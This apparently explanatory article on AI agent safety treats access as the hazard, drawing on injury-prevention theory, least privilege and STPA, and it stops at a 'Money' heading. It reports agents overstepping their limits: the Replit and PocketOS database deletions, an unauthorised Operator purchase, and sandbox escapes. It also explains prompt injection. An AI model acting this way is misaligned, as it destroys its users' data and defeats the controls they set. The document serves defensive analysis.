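# Permissions and Access as the Hazard in AI Agent Safety

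## Hazards, barriers and access rights: the ideas needed

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, sending email, running programs or placing orders. The harm an agent can do depends on what the model produces and what that output can reach. A model in a plain chat window can give bad advice, but if the same model is connected to a company's customer database with a password that permits deletion, one mistaken line of output can destroy the records.

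One approach to agent safety therefore treats access itself as the hazard. Analysts list what an agent can reach, work out what damage each connection could allow, and place barriers between the agent and whatever it could damage. They borrow the method from industrial safety, where engineers analyse accidents as flows of dangerous energy. Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where researchers have studied for decades which programs may access which resources.

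### Energy as the cause of injury

Early accident research mostly looked for the failings of the people involved. In 1949 the epidemiologist John E. Gordon took a broader view, pointing out that injuries vary with season, place and social circumstances, much as infectious diseases do. An infectious disease also has an agent in the medical sense, something in the environment without which that disease cannot occur. Gordon treated objects such as a glass-panelled door or a loose board as the agents of injury. In his 1980 paper *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, the physician William Haddon explained that this was a mistake because injuries also happen without doors and boards.

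The psychologist James Gibson had given a better answer in 1961. He wrote that only an exchange of energy can injure a living body, so sources of injury should be classified by the form of energy: mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Three months later Haddon, who had not read Gibson's paper, reached nearly the same conclusion and dealt with some awkward cases. In drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning, he explained, the water or gas interferes with the body's own energy exchange, and in frostbite the cause is a lack of heat.

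Energy injures only when it arrives in amounts or at rates that the body cannot withstand. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, credit Hugh De Haven with first treating injury in these quantitative terms, in work on people who survived falls of up to 150 feet. They also mention a researcher, Stapp, who was properly strapped in and slowed from 632 miles per hour to a stop in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury, an average deceleration of about twenty times the acceleration of gravity. So an engineer can sometimes prevent injury by slowing the energy down or keeping it away from people, without removing it.

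The current in an overhead power line can kill, but the town below needs it, so the electricity company leaves the wire live and hangs it out of reach. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) reprints the 1973 passage in which Haddon gives this example, under the fifth of ten strategies for reducing damage. The height of the wire protects a curious child and a careless adult equally. Haddon made the same point about insulation and machine guards, which prevent injuries whether or not anyone knows why people touch the wire or the machine. But someone carrying a long metal ladder can still touch the overhead wire with it, and the workers who repair the line need some other barrier because their job takes them up to it.

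Haddon preferred measures he called passive, which work without any action by the person they protect, to active ones, which people must remember to take. Baker and Haddon's evidence came from attempts to increase seat belt use. A television campaign shown repeatedly on one of a community's two cable networks did not raise belt use, and warning lights and buzzers in 1972 cars made no substantial difference. Even in cars that would not start until the front-seat occupants dealt with their belts, only about half of drivers wore them, compared with a quarter in other cars. The CDC, the US public health agency, cites an estimate that federal vehicle standards derived from Haddon's approach saved 328,551 lives from 1960 to 2002. Because the estimate covers all the standards together, it is better evidence for the general approach than for any one device.

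### Hazard, barrier and target

Accident investigators turned Haddon's idea into a working model. In the late 1960s, US energy officials began the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, or MORT, a large diagram of questions for investigating accidents and auditing safety programmes. Under MORT, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Hazard Analysis* (2011), an accident happens when an uncontrolled transfer of energy harms a person or object. Barriers can confine the energy at its source, protect the target, or separate the energy from the target in space or time. On the power line, insulation confines the current, rubber gloves protect the repair worker, and the pylons keep the wire away from everyone else.

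In EG&G Idaho's *Barrier analysis*, a report for MORT users, the investigator considers the energy, the target, and the barriers between them, including any that should exist but don't. MORT users also distinguish incidents from accidents. The textbook chapter *Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis* defines an incident as an unwanted flow of energy, which becomes an accident when it strikes a target and does harm. The distinction also applies to software. An agent that deletes a table from a test copy of a database has caused an incident, but if it had held the password to the live copy, the same command would have caused an accident.

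The definition of a barrier is less settled. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, found no common definition across industries and proposed a wide one that covers any physical or non-physical means planned to prevent, control or mitigate an accident. To keep almost everything from counting as a barrier, Sklet reserved the word for things that act directly on the course of an accident and called the rest, such as the testing of gas detectors, risk influencing factors. By the same reasoning, a rule that makes a bank refuse transfers over a set amount is a barrier against a misbehaving agent, while a training course for the staff who supervise the agent is a risk influencing factor.

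The hazard in the model need not be energy. Haddon extended the strategies to every environmental hazard, and his examples included toxins, oil spills and governments that wage war. When the model is applied to AI agents, the hazard is the access an agent holds or can obtain. The target is any person, data, account or system that this access could damage. A barrier is anything that prevents, limits or slows the harmful flow between hazard and target, or repairs the damage afterwards.

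### What an AI agent consists of

The model takes in text and generates text (many models handle images too), and by itself it does nothing else. The harness is an ordinary program that sends text to the model, carries out any action requested in the output, and sends the result back to the model, in a loop. Tools are the functions that the harness can run on request, such as a web search, a calendar, or a shell, which executes typed commands on a computer. Credentials are the passwords, keys and login sessions that those tools use to access accounts. All of this runs on a machine with its own files and network connections.

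Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* has a similar list: model, harness, tools and environment. It points out that the same agent can reach different data, with different stakes, on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* likewise reserves the word "agent" for the full system that acts in an environment. This usage matters for an analysis of access because most of the access sits outside the model, so replacing the model with a newer one changes none of the passwords.

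### One tool call, from text to effect

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions, the name of the current folder and the user's request. It also adds a note on the sandbox, which limits the files and networks that shell commands can reach.

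The model's output then includes a short structured passage that names the shell tool and gives the command `cat README.md`, which displays the file. This passage is only text, so the computer has not touched the file yet. The harness reads the passage, runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times, and a later call may edit the file. It ends when the model writes a message for the user without another tool call.

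Developers can place two kinds of control along this route. A content filter is a classifier or rule that examines the content of text or a proposed action and blocks what looks harmful. A permission check compares a request with rules about which actions the agent may take on which resources.

| Stage | What happens in the example | Content filter | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The model generates text that names the shell tool and the command | Judges what the command appears to do | Compares the tool and the command with the harness's rules |
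| Execution | The operating system opens the file | None | Tests whether this user account, inside this sandbox, may open the file |
| Return | The harness adds the file's contents to the prompt | Looks for planted instructions in the contents | None |
| Reply | The model generates a message for the user | Judges the wording of the message | None |

When a tool call goes to an outside service, such as an email provider, that service runs its own permission check by testing the credential.

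Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has controls of both sorts. InfoQ (2026) reports that in its optional auto mode, a filter inspects file contents, command results and web pages before they enter the prompt, and adds a warning when a text looks malicious. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic gives Claude Code new 'auto mode'*, a classifier also reviews each proposed action and blocks those that look risky, such as file deletion. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the model lacks context about its environment, and that it sometimes blocks a harmless one.

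Claude Code instead has its harness check each request against deny rules, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Anthropic states in the documentation that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules, so instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts but do not change the rules. A user can add a hook, a script that runs before the rules are checked, but a hook's approval cannot override a deny rule.

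A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same request, but a classifier built on a language model may not. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that if a probabilistic check correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. A fixed rule can still be wrong, however. For example, a rule that allows deletion in a folder also allows deletion of the wrong file there.

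Lecture slides from UT Austin sort an agent's settings under two questions: what it can touch and when it must ask. Rules that make the agent ask depend on the user's attention, which is a weakness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. In Haddon's terms, an approval prompt is an active measure, like a seat belt, while a rule that denies is a passive one.

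### The vocabulary of access

An *affordance* is a means by which an agent can act on the world, such as internet access or an email tool. Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal. A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance in a stated way. In Anthropic's example, a user might let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Claude Code's rules show the difference. According to Anthropic, if a user denies the shell tool by name, the harness removes the tool from the model's prompt, and the agent loses that affordance. If the user denies only commands that begin with `rm`, which deletes files, the tool stays and the harness blocks the matching calls.

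*Authority* is everything an agent can bring about, directly or through other programs, agents and people. It is often wider than a list of permissions suggests. Guidance on Claude Code from the University of Vermont identifies two routes to the same files: the built-in tools for reading and editing, and the shell with any program it starts. A control on one route does not automatically cover the other. If a user forbids the built-in reading tool to open a file of passwords but lets the agent run Python, a Python script can still copy the passwords into the prompt unless another barrier blocks it. Bolin mentions a similar gap in Codex, whose sandbox covers only its bundled shell tool, so tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

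In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*: a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues apply it to an agent asked to comment on issue 745, an entry in a project's task list on the website GitLab. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. The developer of a phone app can work out its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed job, whereas an agent's job depends on what the user asks for and may change with the next request.

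An agent that works in the user's own browser usually has far more access than it needs. Because the user is already logged in, the agent acts with the user's permissions, whether it is posting a comment or deleting the project. Security researchers call this *ambient authority*, meaning authority that a program has because of where it runs or whose account it uses, without presenting a permission for each action. An agent with ambient authority can become a "confused deputy", a program that outsiders trick into using its authority on their behalf.

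The usual way to trick an agent is *prompt injection*, in which text that the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds an email telling it to forward the last ten messages to an attacker's address; a vulnerable model might comply. A filter that blocked every instruction in outside material would break the agent, because some of those instructions are useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation, for example, has to change an agent's behaviour. They distinguish harmful instructions from useful ones by their source and by how far they change the task, and add that current agents have trouble establishing the source.

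The word *capability* has two meanings in discussions of AI agents. AI researchers use it for what a model can do when well prompted and equipped, such as writing working code. "Model ability" is a clearer name for that. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants a limited right to use it, and calling this a "capability token" avoids the confusion. A Unix file descriptor is close to such a token. When a program opens a file for reading, the operating system gives it a descriptor that it can use to read that file, but not to write to it or open another. A model's ability and the tokens it holds can vary independently. A mediocre model may hold a token for a hospital's records when a much more able model holds none, and revoking that token would remove the access without changing the model's ability.

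The proposal is to track an agent's access the way a safety engineer tracks stored energy: how much there is, where it could flow, and what stands in the way. An electricity company that hangs its wires out of reach does not have to predict why someone would grab one. Similarly, an analyst who knows that an agent cannot open a certain account does not have to predict which email or mistake would have led it to try. The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike electricity, may search for a way around a barrier. But access is still something definite that the analyst can count and reduce. The open questions are whether limiting access contains harm better than filters that judge what agents read, write and propose, and how much useful work the limits prevent.

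## Deciding whether access is the right hazard to analyse

In July 2025 a programming agent from Replit deleted an entire database, although its user had told it not to change the code. An analyst who wants to prevent a repeat could study the model to find out what damage it can do and how often it ignores instructions. Another could study the model's outputs and build a filter that recognises destructive commands. A third could study access and ask why the agent had a password that permitted deletion. The broadest approach is to study the states of the whole system, including the people who supervise the agent, and look for combinations of conditions that lead to a loss.

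An analyst can combine these choices, but each calls for different work. Testing a model takes experiments, and the results may not hold for the next model. The analyst can compile much of an access list by reading configuration files. Studying the whole system means finding out who gives orders to whom and how quickly anyone would notice a mistake.

### Apollo Research's case for access

In a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue for starting with access. They write about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, and they use the term only for events that could harm at least a whole country. By that standard, the Replit deletion was only a "deviation", as was the case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's consent after being asked only to find the cheapest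 option.

They accept that a framework based on a model's abilities and tendencies would be ideal, but think researchers disagree too much to build one. Two leading documents, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the International AI Safety Report, list overlapping but different abilities and tendencies. Both include deception and self-replication. The Safety Report adds persuasion and offensive hacking, among others, while the Code adds behaviours such as seeking power. Researchers also dispute what each ability consists of, for example whether a model that can survive and adapt on its own would also have to copy itself to become dangerous.

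No one has established how much of an ability is too much. When Stix and colleagues wrote, Anthropic had set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind had set one at the point where a model has substantially accelerated AI progress. Stix and colleagues point out that neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control, and that a threshold for one ability usually leaves out the danger of several abilities combined.

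Access has no agreed threshold either. Nobody has established how many customer records are too many for an agent, or how large a spending limit is too large. But an analyst doesn't need a threshold to ask whether the task requires a given permission. If it doesn't, the company can withdraw the permission the same day.

The framework of Stix and colleagues has three parts, each with its own questions.

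| Part | Meaning | Questions for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The use of the AI system together with the place where it works | Are the stakes high? Could a failure spread to connected systems? Do the remaining risks outweigh the benefits? |
| Affordances | Its means of acting on the world | Does the task need this one? What else could the system do with it? Can permissions narrow it? Could the system manipulate someone into adding more? |
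| Permissions | Its authorisations to use those means | Is this the minimum for the task? Do the benefits justify the loss of human oversight? Could the system manipulate someone into granting more? |

The risk depends on both the setting in which an AI is deployed and the task it is given. An army that uses AI only to scan and transliterate old documents takes a smaller risk than one that uses it to select targets. The stakes are high where a malfunction would do severe damage and where complexity or lack of time would help it spread. Stix and colleagues put critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research in this group. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

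An agent needs both an affordance and a permission before it can act. For example, an AI system might be able to reach a social media site and read the posts but have no permission to publish. If another system has permission to publish but no way to reach the site, an analyst should still record that permission, because it would take effect as soon as someone gave the system a web browser for another purpose.

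Stix and colleagues also work through an agent that manages a personal inbox. Its proposed affordances are email, a readable calendar, the internet and the user's files, and it may read, send and delete messages and download attachments. Two items fail the test of necessity. The agent can answer messages without the internet, and it can tidy the inbox by archiving, which the user can undo. The analyst then narrows what remains:

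- The agent can attach files only from a folder that the user fills, or the user approves each message before it goes out.
- The calendar shows when the user is busy but gives no details of appointments.
- The agent sees only the current email thread, which protects other correspondence but makes the agent less useful.
- It downloads no attachments, or only small files of safer types.

The example leaves out prompt injection, a serious omission because any stranger can write to the inbox. Most of the cuts to the agent's access would still help against it. An agent that sees only busy and free times cannot reveal a medical appointment, either by mistake or on instructions in an attacker's email.

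Stix and colleagues concede that restrictions make an AI system less useful, so companies and governments will have growing economic and strategic reasons to loosen them. They also concede that more advanced systems may persuade or compel people to grant more access, or may get around the restrictions on their own. They therefore recommend the framework for now and the near future, and expect it may not be enough later.

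### Who supports least privilege

The narrower principle of least privilege has wide support. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should apply it to agents, along with Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) names it as one of three basic design principles, along with using several different defences and checking every access to a sensitive resource.

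The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that lists least privilege as the first of its ten principles. The report says that permissions should change with the task and that someone should explicitly authorise every increase. It describes the principle as one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement, citing official guidance from Singapore, the United States and China, but notes that it is not yet an enforceable rule. It also warns that developers cannot apply the principle alone, because the organisations that install an agent often decide what it can reach.

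This support does not show how well least privilege works. Zhang and colleagues report that their design, AgentSandbox, greatly reduced privacy risks while agents stayed useful. But AgentSandbox combines least privilege with filters and a firewall, so the result does not show how much of the reduction came from limiting access. None of these groups recommends relying on access limits alone.

### Where access differs from energy

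Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), pointed out that the most common accident models assume an uncontrolled release of energy or interference with its flow. But lost or incorrect information can also cause physical, scientific and financial losses. Replacing energy with access answers part of this objection, since an analyst can trace a leak of records as a flow from the agent to an outsider. Incorrect information is harder to analyse this way. An agent that can only read sales figures may still report them wrongly, and the harm then comes from a manager acting on the report.

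Energy also has a unit, so an engineer can measure both a fall and a collision in joules, but a permission to read medical records and a $500 spending limit have no common unit. The analyst has to estimate the possible loss from each connection separately, in money, records or hours of lost service, and then use judgement to rank those losses. In the method's defence, many individual limits do have numbers. Halving a spending limit, for example, halves the most that an agent can spend by mistake.

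Access can be copied, unlike a physical hazard such as fuel. A tank that leaks fuel holds less afterwards, but an agent that sends a password to a stranger still has the password, so inspecting what the agent holds would not reveal the leak. The analyst therefore has to ask where copies could go and how someone would cancel them. An administrator who cancels a password makes every copy worthless at once, which is impossible with spilled fuel, but nobody can recall the data it protected, such as customer records, once that data has left the company.

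**New grants.** An administrator can create new authority with a click, whereas energy has to come from an existing source. Authority can also grow when nobody changes the agent's permissions. Karp (2026), in an online discussion of security terms, describes someone who has permission only to call a service but also has authority over the database the service updates in response. If the service's owner later lets it issue refunds, every caller may gain authority over refunds. An agent may also find access that nobody meant to grant it, such as a password left in a file.

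An access list can therefore go out of date soon after the analyst finishes it. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the permissions and authority a program has now from those it could eventually have, and an analyst of agents needs to consider both. The defender can point to systems that use capability tokens throughout, where a program can gain access only through its existing connections. An analyst can follow those connections to find the most access the program could ever obtain, but can't find such a limit for an agent that works in its user's logged-in browser.

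Permissions can also accumulate over time. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose staff use a coding agent. They describe how exceptions to the permission rules could build up over months as staff try to get more done, with each exception reasonable by itself. In the published safety frameworks, they found a named role with authority to widen a deployment but none with authority to narrow it. They suggest that auditors track the number and age of permission exceptions. They had no records from a real company, so they could not check whether exceptions build up this way in practice.

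An agent may persuade its user to approve a request for access, whereas a physical hazard such as electric current cannot influence the people who maintain the barriers against it. The analyst therefore has to treat the people who can grant access as part of the route to harm, not as a fixed barrier. A company can reduce this risk by giving the power to grant access to someone who never deals with the agent, and by setting some limits that nobody can lift during a task. However, a company that wants the work done will always have someone who can change those limits.

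The most serious difficulty with treating access as the hazard is that an agent often needs the same permission to do its job that it could use to cause harm. The current in Haddon's power line is also both useful and dangerous, but it reaches houses by one path and a careless climber by another, so the electricity company can block the second without blocking the first. An agent sends helpful and harmful emails through the same tool, so removing the tool blocks both. Analysts can narrow the permission by recipient, amount or folder, but beyond a certain point they have to consider what the agent is doing and when.

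### Finding unsafe actions that the rules permit

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the four steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for examining actions in their context. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or programs, showing the commands each one sends and the feedback it receives. Next, they look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. Finally, they work out why a controller might give such a command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

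Unlike analysts who follow Haddon, STPA users define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions and that the system never needs to be in. Leveson and Thomas explain that two aircraft being too close together is a hazard, but "aircraft in flight" is not, because aircraft are meant to fly. By this definition, an agent's permission to send email is not a hazard if its job requires email. The hazard would be the wrong person having private information.

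A controller can make a system unsafe in four ways: by failing to give a command when the system needs it, by giving one when it does harm, by giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Context matters because the same automatic braking command that stops an aircraft after landing can cause a crash during take-off. A list of permissions would show only that the system may brake, and would omit the danger that it fails to brake. Restricting access cannot make an agent do something it has neglected.

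Leveson and Thomas describe accidents in which every part worked as designed. In one, a US Navy pilot following a test plan tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. The software was designed to choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. In another, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The movement of the local ferries set off the device, so a barrier against theft stopped the ferry service until tow trucks could clear the decks.

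*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. Carlucci and colleagues found an example when they applied STPA to their coding agent. Safety staff might order an agent to stop only after it had done the damage, because the warning came late or their own procedure was slow. An analyst who looked only at the agent's permissions could easily miss this delay.

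Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. However, Leveson developed the theory behind STPA. The comparisons were also with methods such as fault trees, which analysts use to trace an accident back to failures of individual parts, so they do not show how STPA would compare with an access analysis of an AI agent. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They also do not estimate likelihoods, because there is too little public data.

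### From STPA to rules on tool use

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers could turn the results of STPA into rules that a program can enforce. Its example is an agent that uses three tools to resolve calendar clashes. The tools list events, change an event and send email. A user who already has a work meeting adds an appointment at the same time for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. The agent needed all three tools for its job and nobody attacked it, so a check for unnecessary permissions would have found nothing wrong.

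The analysts begin by identifying the people the agent affects and what they value. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting want to hear about changes promptly. Each value implies a possible loss, and the analysts derive two requirements from these losses. Notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must tell everyone at the meeting about a change.

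These requirements are still too vague for a program to check, so Doshi and colleagues restate them in terms of data and tool calls. Details of an event are private to its attendees, and no email may contain information that its recipient is not allowed to see. Each change to an event must lead directly to one email to every attendee. Developers can then enforce these statements with four kinds of rule.

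| Rule | Effect | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Forbids a flow of data or a sequence of calls | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires an action | After each change, the agent must email every person attending |
| Allowlist | Lets a safe action proceed without asking | The first email to each person after a change |
| Confirmation | Makes the user decide | Whether to include private information |

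A separate program would check each tool call before it runs, so the agent could not skip the rules. The mustlist addresses harm from actions the agent fails to take, which least privilege cannot do. A crude rule can still interfere with the agent's work. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks email once the agent has listed the events. Applied strictly, this policy could stop the agent from telling anyone about the change, since the agent has to look at the calendar to find the clash.

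They tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches a logical model of a system for sequences of steps that break a rule. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak into an outside email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify people under the rules. The result covers only a simplified model and sequences of limited length, and they had yet to build the program that would check a real agent's calls. The rules also depend on accurate labels for private data, which tool suppliers would have to provide. They consider the approach more practical for agents with one narrow job than for general assistants.

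An analyst can use both methods. For an agent with tools, access is the better place to start, because a list of permissions is quicker to make and removing each unnecessary permission also prevents misuse that nobody foresaw. STPA takes more judgement and is most worth doing for the remaining permissions, which the agent needs but could still misuse.

### Harms that need little or no access

An analyst can test whether a harm lies outside an access analysis by imagining the agent without tools and asking whether the harm could still happen. A chatbot without tools can tell a patient the wrong dose of a drug or explain to a poisoner how to choose one. It can also manipulate people, for example by agreeing with a troubled user's harmful beliefs day after day.

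Some of these harms could be large. Stix and colleagues include a scenario by the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which an email-writing assistant gradually makes people more anxious about writing to one another and quicker to take offence, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues estimate that if the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder rose by one percentage point as a result, the extra medical costs would be about $6.3 billion a year. The one-point rise is their assumption, so the figure shows only the possible scale. An assistant like this might need only permission to suggest words, so an access analyst would probably approve it.

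In a broad sense, a chatbot has authority over anything it can persuade its readers to do. But an analyst cannot list everything that millions of readers have access to, and the chatbot's developer cannot revoke that access. Barriers against harm done through readers have to go elsewhere, such as in the model's training, in filters on its output, or around the dangerous things a reader might try to obtain. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen its customers' orders without knowing who or what advised them.

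## Listing the credentials, tools, money and compute an agent can use

An analysis of access starts with an inventory of everything the agent can use and what each item allows. The analyst records what the agent could do, whatever its owner intended. If a developer made a key for one small job but the key also permits deletion, the analyst lists deletion too. The analyst also lists any key in a file the agent can read, even if nobody meant the agent to have it.

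Most entries are credentials, tools, money or compute (computing power). The same seven fields suit all four kinds.

| Field | What the analyst records | An entry that needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The account, folder, database or service | "The whole account" |
| Operation | Reading, writing, deleting, sending, paying or changing permissions | Full administrator rights |
| Limit | The most the agent can do, per action and per period | None |
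| Lifetime | When the access ends if nobody does anything | Never |
| Holder | Every agent, person and program that can use it | A key that several agents share |
| Undo | Whether someone can reverse the effect, how, and by when | Only the supplier can, if it chooses to |
| Growth | How the agent could obtain more | The agent can edit its own settings |

The analyst starts with the harness's settings, which list the tools and most of the credentials. The analyst then checks each credential with the service that accepts it, because the service controls what a key permits and a developer's label for the key may be wrong. Next, the analyst logs in to the agent's machine with the agent's user account and searches every file that account can read for more keys. Finally, the analyst tries actions that should fail, such as opening a web page from a machine that supposedly has no internet connection.

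Such trials can reveal access that no settings file lists. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several tests in which AI models escaped their sandboxes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look for answers on the code-sharing site GitHub. A trial connection would probably have exposed that gap. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which no inventory could have listed, so even a careful inventory shows only the minimum that an agent can reach.

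Permissions change and accumulate, so the analyst also has to keep the inventory up to date. In its guidance on agent permissions, Microsoft recommends regular reviews, a named human owner for each agent, and a new approval whenever the agent's work changes materially.

### Credentials

The analyst can count the resources a credential gives access to, the operations it permits on each, and the days until it expires, since no single unit covers all three. Microsoft advises companies to restrict access by resource, data and operation. The inventory should be equally specific, because "access to the file store" could mean reading one folder of public documents or exporting every contract the company has signed.

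An access token's expiry date can understate how long an agent will have access. Some services issue an access token that lasts an hour together with a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. An agent that holds both has access for as long as the refresh token works, which may be months. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

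The holder field matters most when something goes wrong. If five agents share a key, an administrator can't tell from the service's records which of them used it, and cancelling the key stops all five. The analyst also has to find out whether the agent acts under its own identity or a user's. If it acts under a user's, the inventory includes everything that user can open.

Keys that the agent could find are harder to list than keys it was given. They turn up in old scripts, settings files, command histories and emails between colleagues. Programs called secret scanners search for text that matches known key formats, but they can miss a password written in an ordinary sentence. Until the analyst has checked with the service what a stray key permits, they should assume that it carries the widest permissions the service offers.

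### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small American company, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live copy those firms depended on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, the company's founder, Crane, identified the agent as the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing.

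The agent found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token that would allow this, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single command. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane wrote that it also erased the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

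Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. When critics suggested that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," the magazine Information Age reported. The distinction makes no difference for an inventory. The agent had the access because it could read the file and Railway accepted the token.

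Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disagreed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where he listed four levels of access, the narrower ones covering a single workspace or project. The token the agent used had the broadest level, which covers the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. In a later and less reliable retelling, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) wrote that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but the command that both Crane and Abdelwahab printed went to Railway.

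On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Two days later, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reprinted the message in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab confirmed that PocketOS had all its data back and explained that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters.

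PocketOS could not have counted on this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee answered that deletion by a direct command to Railway's programming interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website's dashboard. A correct inventory entry for the token on the day of the accident would therefore have been severe:

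- It opened the whole Railway account and permitted every operation, including deletion.
- It was long-lived, and any program that could read the file could use it.
- The customer could not undo a deletion made with it.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by direct command, but the undo field still needs a separate answer for each operation. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a database's contents without deleting its volume asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because in PocketOS's case the deletion of a volume had triggered Railway's safeguards.

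### Tools

An analyst can list a narrow tool's possible effects by reading its code. A function that takes an invoice number and returns the amount due can do nothing else, unless it has a flaw. The useful measures are the operations the tool offers, the values it accepts and how often the agent may call it.

A shell has no fixed list of actions, so its entry has to cover everything the agent's user account can reach, including the network. The entry for a general web browser likewise has to include every site where the user is logged in. Once the PocketOS agent had the token, it was able to delete volumes with a command that sends web requests, so it did not need a dedicated tool.

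Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's own connector instead, which offers a fixed set of tools and stores no token on the user's disk. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens expire quickly. Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue", since it could still misuse one of those tools. Adding the connector also doesn't shorten the inventory if the agent still has a shell and can read an old token.

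Some agents can add tools themselves. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and similar assistants, which run on a user's own machine and can reach email, calendars, files and the shell. Both users and the agents themselves can install "skills", which are packages of instructions that may include programs. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. Some of these agents can also modify their own code.

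Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the actual tool calls while it works. The same skill can therefore lead to different calls each time it is used. An analyst who lists a skill called "weather report" by its description may miss that the agent can use the shell while following it. It is safer to list every tool the agent could call with that skill, and to record the power to install skills as a separate permission, under growth.

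### Money

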